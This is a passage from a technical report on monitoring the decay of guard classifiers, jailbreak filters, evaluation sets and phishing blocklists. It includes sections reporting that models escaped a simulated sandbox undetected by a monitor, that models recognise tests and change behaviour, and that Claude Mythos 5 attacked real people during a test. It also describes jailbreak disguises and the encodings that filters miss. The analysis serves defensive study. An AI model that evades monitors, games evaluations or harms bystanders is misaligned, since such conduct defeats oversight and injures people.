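Leong also tested the monitor on a mixture of 3,768 harmless prompts. About half came from the original dataset and the rest were general chat, creative writing, long conversations and some code. With DeBERTa's scores, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, the 5.4-fold increase mentioned in the first section. Setting the threshold again on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

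The mixture left out every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5 out of 1, including 62% of the creative writing. The remaining prompts all had low scores, so small differences among those scores were enough to set off the KS alarm. The KS statistic does not depend on the classifier's threshold, unlike the estimated-rate check that Shire and Kim used after model updates.

The frozen window can become stale too. If the restaurants start to write in Portuguese and their harmless prompts score slightly higher, the monitor may keep raising alarms until someone replaces the window. For long-term use, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which moves forward with the traffic. This would reduce alarms about old changes, but it could also hide a slow change. Suppose scores rise by one point a week and the reference always contains last week's scores. The monitor would then never have more than a one-point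 difference to detect, even after scores had risen by 52 points over a year. Keeping both a frozen and a rolling reference would reveal the slow change but produce more alarms to investigate.

### Adapting the classifier after an alarm

After an alarm, Leong tried to limit the damage with conformal prediction, which lets a classifier keep more than one possible label when it is unsure. The method starts from calibration prompts whose labels are known:

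1. For each calibration prompt, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. A large result means a bad error.
2. Find the cutoff that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
3. For a new prompt, compute the same result for each possible label and keep the labels whose results are within the cutoff.
4. If both labels or neither remain, make no decision.

If the cutoff is 0.7, a prompt with a 90% probability of harm gets scores of 0.1 for "harmful" and 0.9 for "harmless", so only "harmful" remains. A prompt with a 60% probability gets 0.4 and 0.6, so both labels remain and a person could decide. As long as new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, coverage, the share of prompts whose correct label is kept, is about 90%.

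When traffic shifts, the old cutoff may be wrong. The adaptation tries to correct it without new labels by giving more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new traffic. A second classifier learns to tell calibration prompts from new ones. Each calibration prompt's weight is that classifier's odds that the prompt belongs to the new group, limited to between 0.1 and 10.

This step failed for three of the four safety classifiers because the second classifier separated the groups perfectly. It learned from only a few hundred prompts, each represented by 768 to 4,096 numbers, so it had many ways to find an accidental difference between the groups. All the calibration prompts then received the same minimum weight of 0.1, which has almost the same effect as no weighting, and the system reported no error. The table shows coverage when the new prompts were reworded harmful ones.

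| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% |

To check the explanation for Text-Moderation, Leong randomly split harmless prompts from one source into two groups. The second classifier still told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on its training prompts, but did no better than chance on others.

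Compressing each prompt's representation to 32 numbers made it harder to separate the groups. On the public jailbreaks, this raised coverage from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the reweighting failed again for both. The gains may also overstate the benefit, because keeping both labels always counts as correct and Leong did not measure how often this happened. All the calibration prompts were harmless, so no way of weighting them could show how the classifier errs on harmful ones.

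### How many labels an audit needs

An operator can also pay people to label a small sample. If a monitor misses a share p of harmful items, the chance of seeing at least one miss among n random harmful items is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a detector misses a fraction p of harmful prompts, a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss requires at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) harmful prompts, or roughly 3/p when p is small. For the frozen jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested, that is 53 prompts at its final miss rate of 5.5% and about 1,500 at its initial rate of 0.2%.

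A single miss is weak evidence of decline, because the fresh detector would also miss at least one of 53 prompts about 10% of the time. A better rule is to label 85 harmful prompts and act only if the detector misses at least two. The stale detector would still miss that many 95% of the time, but the fresh one would do so only 1.3% of the time.

Finding the harmful prompts takes the most work. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample needs about 53,000 prompts to contain 53 harmful ones. At a minute each, reading them takes almost 900 hours. The results still come sooner than the disputes that reveal payment fraud. Labelling mistakes also matter. If readers wrongly label one harmless prompt in 1,000 as harmful, the sample will contain about 53 false cases alongside the 53 real ones, and the monitor will appear to have missed nearly all the false ones.

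### Targeted sampling and its bias

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied how to find misses with fewer labels. Their example was a keyword filter for toxic comments that classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They used a separate classifier to score the comments the filter had let through, then grouped those comments into bins by score. People labelled a few comments from each bin, then more from the bins where the labels varied most. With the best settings, this halved the number of labels needed.

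Sampling suspicious prompts more heavily creates a bias that the operator has to correct. Suppose the purchasing service's monitor passes 990,000 prompts, of which 60 are harmful. A second classifier puts 10,000 of the passed prompts, including 40 harmful ones, in a suspicious bin and the rest, including the other 20, in an ordinary bin. The company labels 1,000 prompts from each bin and finds four harmful ones, all in the suspicious bin. Treating the 2,000 labeled prompts as one random sample would give an estimate of 1,980 missed prompts. Scaling up each bin separately gives an estimate of 40 for the suspicious bin and zero for the ordinary bin.

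The corrected method is unbiased, so its estimates average 60 over many audits. But only about one audit in 50 will find a harmful prompt in the ordinary bin, and that audit will estimate about 1,000 misses. The other 49 will typically estimate 40 and leave out the attacks that neither classifier recognises. Those attacks are the most likely to be new, so part of the budget has to go to prompts that look ordinary.

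The benefit of targeting also depends on how well the scores predict errors. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined bins with heavier sampling of likely errors inside each bin. For a classifier of handwritten digits, this was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, targeting without bins was slightly less efficient than random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly. Adding bins made it 1.65 times as efficient.

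An operator can also save labels by requesting them only after an alarm. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes a system that raises alarms without labels, then requests a batch of labels to confirm that accuracy has fallen. This filters out alarms caused by harmless changes. But an attack that scores like ordinary traffic won't trigger an alarm, so some audits have to follow a fixed schedule.

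## Tests of whether old evaluation sets still measure anything

An operator can reuse a stored test set without labelling new items. Its labels can stay correct for years while the score becomes less and less informative.

### Four ways a test set ages

The attacks in a test set can become obsolete. If the purchasing service tests its guard classifier on jailbreaks from 2023, the score will usually be too high, since developers have trained on those jailbreaks and attackers now use others. The score can also be too low, because a classifier retrained on current attacks may miss an old trick that no longer works on any model, and those misses do no harm. Testing the classifier on a few dozen attacks from the past month would show whether the old score is too high or too low. An outdated test may still rank classifiers correctly, as fixed hate-speech tests mostly did for dated Reddit posts.

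When the monitored model is itself the attacker, a new model can make the stored attacks obsolete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An operator who tested this monitor only on recordings of the earlier models would now overrate it. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. Some of the increase may come from greater skill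 at escaping rather than at avoiding detection.

Test items can also end up in a filter's training data, which makes its score too high. To check for this, an operator can reword the items without changing their meaning. If one filter's detection rate drops from 98% to 85% on the reworded items while other filters lose a point or two, that filter probably learned the original wording.

A test stops separating systems when they all score near the top. By the same calculation as for an audit, a perfect score on 300 harmful prompts is consistent with a miss rate from zero to about 1%. For the purchasing service, that means between zero and ten missed prompts a month. A top score on a capability test gives only a lower limit on what the model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit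 on the model's abilities, although the model still sometimes misread detailed instructions. Adding harder items shows whether systems with similar scores are equally good.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Its score is then too good if it behaves better than usual, or too bad if it misbehaves because the scenario seems unreal. An operator can measure the effect by running the same task with and without the signs of a test.

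### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers often take training and test prompts from the same public collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this inflates test scores. Fomin gathered about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and harmless text such as office emails, then trained activation probes on four language models and tested them in two ways.

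The ordinary test was five-fold cross-validation on the shuffled prompts. In the other test, the probe trained on every dataset except one, then classified the prompts in the one left out. After merging two near-identical datasets, Fomin ran this second test 17 times, leaving out each dataset once.

| Monitored model | AUROC, shuffled | AUROC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
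| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

These AUROC figures may exaggerate the loss. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the study then pools all the scores. If one probe gives higher scores overall than another, harmless prompts from one dataset can score above harmful prompts from another, even when both probes separate harmful from harmless prompts well. Fomin notes that the best threshold varied widely between probes, so differences in scale probably account for part of the loss.

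The results for single datasets avoid this problem, and some are worse. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, the Llama probe missed 0.5% of attacks when it had trained on other Mosscap prompts and 20.6% when it had not. On Enron emails, all harmless, its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two tests used different samples of each dataset, but sampling is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Accuracy on SafeGuard fell by only 1.2 percentage points, perhaps because its prompts resemble those in other collections. The losses also depended on the model. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent attacks, and the probe for the smaller Qwen model caught none.

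One explanation is that the probes learn marks of a dataset instead of signs of an attack. Six of the datasets contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label an Enron email correctly just by recognising its layout. The activations do contain such marks. A classifier trained to name the dataset a prompt came from was right 89.1% of the time using the Llama model's activations, and 96.6% of the time after a sparse autoencoder had split the activations into more interpretable features. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

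Fomin then checked how far the probe relied on such marks, by comparing each feature's weight with and without each dataset in the training data:

retention = smallest value of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets).

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 3%, so nearly all its usefulness came from that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 50%.

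But removing those 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for them, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that indicate harm, which would explain why none of seven standard remedies closed the gap. The gap also persisted in datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, so single-label datasets are not the whole cause.

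Leaving out a dataset reasonably imitates a new source of attacks, because each collection has its own authors, methods and formatting, but it doesn't test how probes perform over time. When Fomin leaves out AdvBench, from 2023, the probe trains on LLMail-Inject, from 2025, which breaks TESSERACT's rule that training data must be older than test data. The result gives the loss per unfamiliar source but no monthly rate, and nobody was trying to evade the probes. If the remaining datasets used methods similar to the missing one's, the test also understates the loss that a truly new source would cause.

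### Two rounds of BELLS

*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed a series of tests for the filters around language models, with separate tests for well-known failures, failures that are new to the filters, and new kinds of system such as groups of agents. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* then compared five specialised filters with general language models on harmful requests, asked both directly and inside jailbreaks.

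The paper's main table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns the wrong way round. For example, the detection rates for direct requests, which the paper also lists by type of harm, average 66.5% for Lakera Guard, and that figure stands in the column for jailbreaks. Here are eight of the eleven systems with the headings exchanged:

| System | Direct requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
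|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 (general) | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard caught four in five jailbreaks but almost no harmful requests made directly, so it would look excellent in a test made up only of familiar jailbreaks. Most of the specialised filters flagged even a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it was placed inside a jailbreak template.

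The jailbreak score depends heavily on the mix of attacks in the test. Role-play and story templates make up about 70% of the weight, simple text changes such as encodings 19%, and prompts that an attacking model refined by trial and error 11%. LLM Guard detected none of the attacks that used encodings such as base64. If it missed every prompt in the 19% group, it must have caught about 99% of the others to reach 79.9%. The same filter would then score about 49% on a test that gave that group half the weight. If attackers switch to encodings, the true detection rate falls in the same way, but the score on the stored test stays at 79.9%.

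*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier paper, updated the comparison by testing 33 systems with new prompts. General models no longer lead on direct requests. The specialised Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of them with no false alarms, and the best general model caught 93.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, so this part of the test can no longer distinguish the top systems.

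The systems still perform differently on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, many of which were ordinary requests wrapped in jailbreak text. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless prompts. Hardly any system could read requests drawn as pictures made of text characters. Half of the systems caught less than 12% of these, and the two that caught most of them also flagged most of the harmless ones.

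The two rounds don't establish that specialised filters improved in a year. Lakera Guard's detection rate for jailbreaks rose from 77.8% in the first round to 95.3% in the second, while its false-positive rate rose from 10.1% to 81.9%. The company may have changed the product, but the jailbreaks also differed between rounds, and the first false-positive rate came from plain harmless prompts. Separating these causes requires running one version of the filter on both sets.

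When a general model is used as a filter, its results also vary with the wording of its instructions. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four different instructions for the same job, and the model caught between 11% and 93% of the prompt injections hidden in other text, with false-positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. A comparison that uses a single instruction may therefore be a poor measure of how well the model could do.

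### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic checks whether a model recognizes tests during automated audits, in which a program puts the model through many scenarios. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the widely available Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the finding matters to ordinary users too.

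The system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, which is cheema's main complaint. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds six cases of bad behaviour, all among the 570 in which suspicion of a test played no part. The overall rate is 0.6%, but the rate among those 570 is 1.05%. The rate in real use could be higher still, because the scenarios most likely to produce bad behaviour are probably also the ones that look most like tests, so the 570 may contain few of them.

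Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

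Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained or more aware of being evaluated, and the scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

The 43% figure comes from Anthropic's audits of its own models, and the rate for older tests could be higher or lower. It does not mean that 43% of older test results are wrong. Models can probably recognise a famous public test more easily, since they may have read about it in training. The clearest implication is for comparisons between models. If a newer model recognises the same test more often, a better score is weaker evidence that the model is safer, even though the test has not changed. Anthropic's *Risk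 Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

A small guard classifier that labels stored prompts is unlikely to suspect a test and change its behavior. But developers also test monitors on the actions of a live model. If that model suspects a test and behaves well, the monitor has fewer bad actions to catch, and those that remain may not be typical.

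### Replacing the items

An operator can counter obsolete attacks and leaked items by replacing the prompts regularly. The slowest part is labelling, and the method that Waibl and colleagues used to build their jailbreak test avoids most of it:

1. Collect plain requests, harmful and harmless, and have people confirm the labels. The study used 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones.
2. Reword the requests that a language model wrote, using another model that is not among the systems under test.
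3. Put every request through each of nine kinds of disguise, such as an encoding, a translation into a rare language, a role-play scenario or a list of harmless questions around it.
4. Give each disguised prompt the label of the request inside it, and discard prompts that the disguise has damaged. The study discarded 74 translations.
5. Run every filter on the same prompts.

BELLS-O's method produced 6,406 labelled prompts from 720 labelled requests. The paper sets no schedule for replacing the prompts, but an operator could write new requests every quarter and repeat the remaining steps.

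The rewording in step 2 addresses a problem the researchers discovered by accident. In their first run, a small Mistral model came first by a wide margin, catching about 97% of harmful requests, but an uncensored Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After another model reworded those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests had changed, so its detection rate on those must have dropped by about nine percentage points. Most likely, the small model had recognized the style of a related model. A filter could gain from this even if it had seen none of the test items in training.

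Newly generated prompts can still use old methods of attack. Waibl and colleagues used a tool called BET, which has 73 ways of framing a request and 75 ways of phrasing it. Choosing one of each gives 5,475 combinations, so an operator could replace the prompts for years, but they would all come from the same 148 components. Each new version of the test will include only attack methods that someone has added to the tool, so the operator also needs reports from investigators, red-teamers or bug bounties.

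### A fixed core and a rotating part

Replacing every prompt makes it hard to compare scores over time, as Lakera Guard's two results show. A partial solution is to keep some prompts fixed and replace the rest, much as Dorn and colleagues separated well-known failures from new ones. Suppose the purchasing company keeps a private core of 500 harmful prompts and adds 500 new ones each quarter. In April it replaces filter A with filter B, and it runs both filters on everything:

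| | Core | January's new prompts | April's new prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter A | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| Filter B | 94% | 95% | 86% |

Filter B catches 86% of April's prompts and filter A catches only 82%, so B is the better filter. Filter A caught 90% of January's prompts, so the prompts have become harder. If the company had tested each filter only on the newest prompts, it would have seen a drop from 90% to 86% and might have concluded that filter B was worse. If filter A no longer runs because its supplier has withdrawn it, the company can still compare the two filters by their scores on the core, 94% against 92%.

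April's prompts may be harder because attackers have changed their methods or because the company's staff happened to write more difficult ones. A third system trained on neither set can help distinguish between these explanations, as OpenAssistant did for the English hate-speech posts. If that system performs as well on April's prompts as on January's, filter A is probably stale.

Using the same prompts for both filters also makes the comparison more precise. On April's prompts, filter A catches 410 and filter B catches 430. Suppose they disagree on 60 prompts, with B catching 40 and A catching the other 20. If the filters were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen just over 1% of the time. If the totals had come from two separate sets of 500 equally hard prompts, equally good filters would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time. The company needs to test harmless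 prompts the same way, or it could mistake a filter that flags everything for an improvement.

Filter B's 95% on January's prompts may be inflated, because the company has good reason to add a quarter's prompts to the training data once the quarter is over, and after that they no longer provide a fair test. The core can leak too. BELLS withheld most of its 2025 prompts, partly to stop developers from gaming the test, but people can apply for access to the 2026 datasets.

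A core that never changes will eventually age in the same ways as a whole test set. The company could replace 50 of its 500 core prompts each quarter with recent ones that both the old and the new filter have classified. Each core would share 90% of its prompts with the one before, and no prompt would stay for more than two and a half years. If scores on the core keep rising while scores on new prompts do not, the company should replace the core sooner.

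## Measurements of blocklists in use

Researchers have tested blocklists of phishing sites for almost as long as browsers have used them. A phishing site imitates a company's website to steal passwords or payment details. New ones appear every day, and anyone can check whether a browser blocks them, so outsiders can measure how long a list takes to add them. They can rarely measure this kind of lag for a company's private guard classifier.

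### From a new page to a warning

Suppose a fraudster puts a copy of a flour supplier's payment page online at nine in the morning, and the first victim visits it immediately. Several things have to happen before a browser blocks the page.

Someone has to discover a phishing page before it can be added to a blocklist. Victims forward the email that sent them there, companies look for imitations of their own sites, and list operators scan spam and web traffic. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, the study of victims' visits from the theory section, Oest and colleagues found that pages appeared in a phishing feed an average of nearly nine hours after the first victim. A phishing feed is a stream of reported addresses that security companies share.

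The list's operator then has to check the page, because a wrong entry would block an honest business. At PhishTank, a public list whose volunteers confirm each report, the median wait grew from over ten hours in March 2009 to over fifty in June. Automated checks are much faster. For *PhishTime* (2020), Oest, Safaei and colleagues reported simple phishing pages to Google, and Chrome showed a warning after a median of 57 minutes. Chrome, Safari and Firefox use Google's list, Safe Browsing.

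Those 57 minutes include distribution, the time a new entry takes to reach the browser. A browser that downloads the list every 30 to 60 minutes, as Chrome did until 2024, adds an average of 15 to 30 minutes. Firefox showed its warnings about ten minutes later than Chrome. The last step, looking up each address the user opens, takes almost no time with a stored list.

With these averages, users would first see a warning on the flour supplier's page at about 6.40 in the evening.

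### The 2009 test

*An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (2009) gave one of the first clear measurements of this delay. It tested eight browser toolbars on 191 phishing sites less than 30 minutes old. Most blocklists caught fewer than 20% of the sites at the start. Twelve hours later, the lists contained 47% to 83% of them. The later figures overstate the protection. Since 63% of the phishing campaigns lasted less than two hours, many of the new entries must have been for attacks that were already over.

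Two of the toolbars also used heuristics, rules that judge a page by its features, and caught significantly more sites at the start. But these sites took a long time to appear on the blocklists, so people who relied on a list alone gained little from the early detection.

None of the toolbars wrongly flagged any of 15,345 legitimate addresses. This is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 1 in 5,000, by the same calculation as for an audit. Checking each entry keeps the lists accurate but delays their updates.

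### Planting harmless phishing sites

For *PhishTime*, researchers made 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal's login page, with the company's permission, and put them online in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020. They built the sites themselves so that they would know exactly when each one went online and what it contained. They registered the domain names six months in advance and made them from random English words, so that the names wouldn't suggest phishing. They reported most of the sites to Google, to the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that runs a large phishing feed, and to four other organisations. For the next week they checked at least every ten minutes whether browsers blocked each site.

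The table shows the share of sites that ended up on Safe Browsing and on SmartScreen, Microsoft's list, with the median delay in hours and minutes.

| Type of site | Safe Browsing, computers | SmartScreen, computers | Safe Browsing, Chrome on phones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain copy | 92.9% (0:57) | 93.2% (2:48) | 57.8% (17:30) |
| Opens only on phones | 100% (0:55) | 100% (2:39) | 0% |
| Behind a bit.ly link | 86.1% (2:58) | 88.0% (12:45) | 25.9% (43:51) |
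| Behind a redirect, and hidden from known crawlers | 84.3% (2:43) | 86.6% (10:01) | 9.3% (11:19) |
| Behind a CAPTCHA puzzle | 0% | 42.6% (3:06) | 0% |
| Appears only after the mouse moves | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Safe Browsing blocked all of the phone-only sites on computers, which could not open them anyway, but none of them in Chrome or Safari on phones. Firefox on phones did block them, so the entries existed and the fault was in how they reached the other two browsers.

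The last two rows show missing entries that faster listing would not fix. A crawler that cannot solve a puzzle or move a mouse never reaches the phishing page, so it finds no grounds for listing the address. SmartScreen flagged some of the puzzle sites only because it misclassified their scrambled code as malware.

More detailed reports can partly make up for a weak crawler. In one round, the researchers reported 54 sites to Google by address alone and another 54 with a screenshot, the page's source code and other evidence. All 108 were visible only from the United States. Google blocklisted 20.4% of the first group and 90.7% of the second, but the median delay rose from 38 minutes to about ten hours.

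In September 2019, Safe Browsing listed only 65% of plain copies, compared with 98% to 100% in the other five rounds. SmartScreen's share fell to 61%. The researchers repeated the round and got the same result. They then looked at sites they had reported only to PayPal. Safe Browsing had listed 44% of these in May but only 9% in September, and PayPal's crawlers had stopped visiting most of them. PayPal acknowledged the fault and fixed it, though other causes may have contributed to the drop.

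The drop is surprising because the researchers had also reported the plain copies directly to Google. It suggests that a list can depend on an outside organisation without its users knowing. The problem would have been hard to notice from the list alone, because a list doesn't show which entries it lacks. The researchers noticed because they knew that all 54 of their plain copies belonged on the list.

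### Following real victims

*Sunrise to Sunset* measured how long real phishing pages operate before anyone reports them, using 4.8 million visits to phishing pages by known customers of one financial company. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Planted sites can't be used to measure this because they have no victims and the researchers reported them immediately.

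A page counts as detected when it enters a feed, nearly nine hours after the first victim, and browsers may take longer to react. To separate the effect of browser warnings from the general fall in visits as an attack fades, Oest and colleagues compared victims whose browsers had built-in warnings with victims in all browsers. Attacks were 72% as successful one hour after detection as they were before it, 44% after two hours, and less than 10% from the seventh hour. Warnings therefore reached their full effect about 16 hours after the first victim, when the average attack had about five hours left.

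Some attacks lasted far longer. The largest ran for 259 days on a hacked website, and blocking individual addresses didn't stop it. It drew 145,306 visits from known customers, though reports named only 41 of its addresses.

The method works only for pages that load something from the company's servers or send victims back to its real website. It covered 39% of the phishing hosts known to have targeted the company, and it leaves out attacks that nobody ever discovered. Planted sites, by contrast, include ones that no list ever catches, and researchers can change one feature at a time to find out why lists miss them. But planted sites represent only the tricks researchers thought to copy, and they don't show how many people a delay harms.

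### How long phishing sites last

Published lifetimes range from minutes to weeks, mainly because the studies measure them between different events. Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024) reports the shortest, and *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest, from a study of 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
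|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Not stated | Not stated | Under 10 minutes for most sites |
| Lee and colleagues | Address appears in the APWG feed | Page stops responding | Median 5.5 hours, mean 54 hours |
| Oest and colleagues | First victim | Last victim | Mean 21 hours |
| Lim and colleagues | Blocklist or feed lists the domain | Owner or registrar gives up the domain | Mean 11.5 days |

A domain can outlast its phishing page by days, which explains much of the difference between the second row and the last. Google's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Lee's group learned of sites from reports and visited them every 30 minutes, so a site that lasted ten minutes would usually be gone before the first visit. Their data probably omits most of the very short-lived sites that Google counts.

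Google's own figures also differ. In its technical account, Google says that most unsafe sites last less than ten minutes, while Li and Bawa gave this as the average lifetime. When lifetimes are as uneven as those in the second row, the median and the mean can differ by a factor of ten.

The lifespan of phishing pages also varied by type. Pages linked from fake US Postal Service parcel notices had a median life of 1.8 hours, compared with 8.7 hours for pages imitating Facebook. Pages whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days. Frequent changes may help a page escape detection, but pages that stay up longer also have more time to change.

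### Why recent coverage looks so low

Lee's group looked up 286,237 phishing addresses on Safe Browsing and found only 18.4% of them. For those, the median listing delay was 5.8 hours and the mean was 4.5 days. *ReDence* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding scam websites, reports similarly low coverage. Safe Browsing blocked 16.3% of the scams at first and 33.0% a week after the researchers reported them. SmartScreen's coverage rose from 15.2% to 31.3%, and that of Norton Safe Web, the best of four products, rose from 20.1% to 46.1%.

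These figures are much worse than the 92.9% in *PhishTime*, but they don't show that the list deteriorated sharply. The planted sites in *PhishTime* were simple, stayed online all week and were reported directly to Google. Half of the real sites in the APWG feed disappeared within 5.5 hours, and an operator can't confirm a phishing page that is no longer online. The unlisted sites had a median life of 2.7 hours and the listed ones 7.9 hours, which fits the explanation that many sites disappeared before they could be confirmed.

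Coverage also varies widely by type of scam. In *ReDence*, Safe Browsing initially covered 44.1% of the sites that steal login details but only 7.9% of other scams. Those other scams made up about three quarters of the sample, which kept overall coverage low.

Another reason, Lee and colleagues suggest, is that Google isn't a member of APWG and can't see its feed. In 2019, however, 98.1% of the planted sites that the researchers reported only to APWG reached Safe Browsing. Either the sharing arrangements have changed since then, or most of the real sites disappeared or were hidden before Google could check them. Lee's group also searched the downloadable version of Google's list, so they may have missed entries that exist only on Google's servers.

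The paper describes its most quoted result in two different ways. In one place it reports that 83.93% of listings came after the site was already down, which would mean that only about 3 in 100 of the phishing sites were on the list while they were still online. Elsewhere it describes 83.93% as the share of sites that went down sooner than the average listing delay of 4.5 days. That would be a much weaker finding, because a few very slow listings raise the average and half of the listings took less than six hours.

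### Google's move to real-time checks

In 2024, Google changed Chrome's standard protection so that it checks most addresses against the list on Google's servers. A new entry can then protect users as soon as it exists. Sending Google every address that a person opens would reveal their browsing history, so the system works like this:

1. Chrome converts the address into a 32-byte hash and keeps only the first four bytes.
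2. It encrypts these four bytes and sends them to a server run by another company, Fastly.
3. Fastly removes the user's network address and passes the request to Google, mixed with requests from other users.
4. Google decrypts the four bytes and returns the full hashes of all listed addresses that begin with them.
5. Chrome compares these with the full hash of the page and shows a warning if one matches.

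Fastly can see who is making the request but not which page it concerns, while Google receives the four bytes but not the user's network address. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion combinations. If the list has ten million entries, roughly the number Lee's group collected, a harmless web address has about a 0.2% chance of sharing its first four bytes with a listed one. The comparison in step 5 prevents a false warning in these cases.

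Chrome still uses stored data in several situations. It keeps a list of addresses known to be safe and checks those only against the older, downloaded blocklist. If attackers hacked one of these pages, Chrome might not warn users until the next download. Chrome also reuses the results of earlier checks until they expire, and it temporarily returns to the downloaded list if Google's server repeatedly fails to answer.

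The change removes the delay in distributing the list, but Google still needs time to discover and check a site. The fastest warnings in *PhishTime* came about 20 minutes after the researchers' reports, when a site that lasted ten minutes would already be gone. Real-time checks can stop such a site only if Google finds it much sooner than that. Google says the standard mode protects only against sites it has already confirmed as unsafe, and it recommends a stricter mode that also uses machine learning to judge pages. The 25% increase in blocked phishing attempts was Li and Bawa's forecast, so it is not evidence of how well the change worked.

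### Entries that outlast the threat

Blocklists have long contained obsolete entries. The Register (2007) reported that a researcher had found that 83% of the sites on Google's phishing list were no longer available. Kührer, Rossow and Holz (2014) examined 19 malware blocklists and found many parked domains, which are names without a real website behind them.

After the last round of *PhishTime*, the researchers replaced all their planted pages with error messages and waited for the blocklists to remove them. The earliest removal came 29 days after the original report. If a typical list keeps every entry for at least 29 days and the average site is online for 54 hours, then at most 8% of entries point to a live page at any time. This is a rough estimate that combines data from different years.

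Most obsolete entries do no harm because nobody visits the address. The exceptions are entries for addresses that honest people use. About a third of the domains in the study by Lim and colleagues belonged to hacked legitimate websites, whose entries become obsolete once the owners clean up the sites.

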